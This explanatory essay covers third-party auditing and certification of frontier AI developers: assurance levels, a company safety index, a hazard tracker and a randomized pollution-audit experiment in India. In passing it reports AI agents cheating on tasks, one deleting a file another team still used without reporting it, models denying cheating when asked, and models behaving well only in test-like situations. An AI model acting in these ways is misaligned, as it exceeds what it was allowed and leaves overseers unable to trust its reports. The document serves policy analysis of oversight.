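*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for these audits.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
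| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of a model's inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
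| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests and interview a few key staff, but largely take the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and compare written policies with what staff do. At AAL-3, they follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds rewards for whistleblowers and checks on the computing hardware, and should be strong enough to verify a treaty between hostile countries.

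Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Auditors had piloted AAL-1 by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be feasible in 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

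These levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The tiers of Cyber Essentials and the EU Cloud Code also differ only in how compliance is checked, but every holder has to meet the same requirements. AALs have no such requirements, so an "AAL-2" badge would mean little unless it also gave the audit's result.

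If developers started to advertise their levels, AAL-1 could easily become a cheap signal. It costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, and a developer that hides its problems can probably pass. AAL-2 can catch sloppy practices and cherry-picked test results, so a careless developer would have to change something to get a good report. The step between the two levels therefore matters more than their similar names suggest. Some of the co-authors work for firms that could profit from more auditing, including AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

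### Ratings that developers can't refuse

A developer that expects to fail an audit can choose not to apply for one, but it can't opt out of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Previous grade |
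|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated |

The three companies with an F probably wouldn't have applied for a certificate that showed it. But the ratings don't seem to have raised standards so far. Of the eight companies in both editions, one got a better grade and four got worse ones. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is only weak evidence that public pressure fails, because the grades might have fallen further without the index, and the experts may expect more as models become more capable.

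The index mainly assesses what companies do and disclose. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Companies can also somewhat influence their scores, since some of the evidence comes from an optional survey.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which rates the models themselves. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Across 25 such scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

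### What a score shows that a tier hides

In the safety index, a C+ requires 2.3 points. OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower than OpenAI. The letter grades hide this gap between the two companies. They also suggest that OpenAI dropped a whole step since the previous edition, but the scores cast doubt on a drop that large.

A published score also rewards progress at every point on the scale, so developers have no threshold to stop at. Suppose a certifier gave a mark to every model that cheats in fewer than 10% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would get it, and Google would gain nothing from cutting the rate to 1%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%, would fail along with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it cheats far less than Flash does. The three models differ so widely that a single tier for all of Google could mislead its customers.

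However, scores can make small differences look more meaningful than they are. If the index's seven experts count equally, OpenAI would have earned a C+ if one of them had graded it a third of a letter higher, which would have added about 0.04 points to its score. Gray Swan's rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, but the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Buyers may also pay more attention to a tier than to the score beside it, as British home buyers do. A scheme could publish a tier along with the score and its margin of error, but the tier would bring back some of the incentive to stop at a threshold.

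### Training towards the test

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on that test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data, but a developer can still write similar tasks and train on those. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

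Training on tasks similar to the test is fine if it teaches a model to stop cheating in general, but the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. An evaluator could check for this by writing new scenarios of a different kind. Suppose a model's cheating rate falls from 20% to 2% on the usual scenarios. A rate of 3% on the new ones would suggest a real improvement, whereas 18% would suggest that the developer had mostly trained for the test.

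A model's result on one test can also be a poor guide to its result on another. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent with hidden instructions, but they did worse than OpenAI's on cheating. A certifier that combined such results into one tier would have to decide how much each counts, and a model could then make up for weakness in one area with strength in another, as buildings can under LEED.

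### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Developers would normally choose and pay their own auditors, as hotels, defence contractors and AIUC-1's customers do in some form. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in Gujarat, India.

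Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors had to measure each plant's pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a new licence every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

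The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which began in 2009 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees so that it covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
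- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without telling auditors beforehand. This showed how far the readings reported by each group of auditors were from the true values.

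| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% were. The bunching came from false reports, not from plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Studies of home energy certificates struggled to separate these explanations because nobody measured the homes again.

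Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was clearly lower, by 0.30 standard deviations, but the difference in air pollution was too small to rule out chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings.

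Most of the reductions came at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Better auditing therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to act on the results.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests this part helped. The researchers expected some parts to fail alone. For example, a fixed fee wouldn't help much if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

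### Could AI auditors work the same way?

A central body could collect fees from developers, assign their auditors and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. With five developers and AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, it would need about $5 million a year plus the cost of the repeat tests. Auditors in Gujarat faced a one-in-five chance of a repeat check, but with only five audits a year, it would make more sense to check part of every one.

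Brundage and colleagues partly address this. At AAL-2, they ask auditors to disclose their terms and avoid depending on a few clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The weak vetting of CMMC's assessors shows why such a body would need to do more than check paperwork.

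Engineers in Gujarat agreed on how to measure pollution, so a second reading could expose a false one. With AI, two honest teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because one team was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Gujarat's plants also had to be audited, and the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it was assigned a strict auditor. Random assignment of auditors would probably last only if the leading developers' customers, insurers or governments insisted on the certificate.

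### Practical obstacles

It is hard to keep auditors independent when there are so few developers. An auditor who loses one of five possible clients loses a fifth of the market, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. There are also too few developers to evaluate the scheme by comparing large groups of certified and uncertified ones.

Testing methods are still immature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encouraged other evaluators to check their test records for cheating by models. A certifier that sets a threshold on an unreliable test may certify the wrong models. The certifier could first require developers to follow good testing procedures and add thresholds for results later, but a certificate for procedures alone would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

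Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's newest reports include three Gemini 4 models from a nine-day period in November 2026. Even if a model stays the same, its developer can give it new tools or loosen a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after releases and accidents, and automatic monitoring for the rest. The certificate would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. This is much stricter than LEED, which lets a building keep its tier.

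An auditor with deep access could leak a model or its developer's methods. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. To reduce that risk, auditors could work on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, as advisers do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that lets each side keep its secrets from the other, but only on small systems. Developers could still withhold the most useful evidence from the published report, as Anthropic did with METR's review.

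There may also be too few qualified auditors. Schellman was both the first accredited American certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Checking a company's procedures takes different skills from discovering what a frontier model can do, and people who can do the latter can often earn more from developers. If a government required AAL-2 before enough auditors were available, it could face the kind of shortage the Pentagon cited when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

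### When rivals agree on a standard

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to design a scheme together. A shared test for dangerous abilities helps buyers compare products, but an agreement not to release models above a certain level looks more like competitors restricting supply, even if their reason is safety.

According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but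 welcomed guidance from regulators.

An outside certifier reduces the antitrust risk if it writes the standard and each developer decides separately whether to join. Requirements to test models or protect their weights also seem legally safer than limits on what developers may sell. The strictest tiers are therefore the hardest to agree on, because a tier that can stop a release does more for safety than one that requires a report but also restricts competition more.

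### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

Voluntary tiers can help prepare for a legal minimum, as Singapore's device labels did for its Level 2 rule on routers. An AI scheme could train auditors and show what audits cost and which tests work before a legislature makes any of those tests compulsory. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would give developers a reason to take part before any general law requires it.

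The opposing worry is that developers will use a certificate to argue that no law is needed, or that an easy first tier will become the legal minimum. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the safety index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement. Singapore's example also supports this worry. Its government announced the rule more than five years after launching the scheme, and AI developers could release many generations of models in that time. A voluntary scheme with a fixed date to become law would be less likely to cause delay.

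Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside tests and host evaluators inside the company. Under the plan, the government could also block risky training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

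The usual form of this charge is that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A $1 million audit would take a fifth of a startup's $5 million budget, but only 0.2% of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. A law with a similar threshold would spare most small firms that expense. A more plausible version of the charge is that leading developers would help write tests they already pass, much as the industry association in Fischer and Lyon's model sets its tiers where its members earn the most. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training could also hurt Anthropic, which counts somewhat against the charge.

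Making the tests mandatory wouldn't prevent capture if developers could still choose their testers. Gujarat's audits were compulsory under the old system, and the regulator shut off power to about a tenth of the plants in a year, but auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings.
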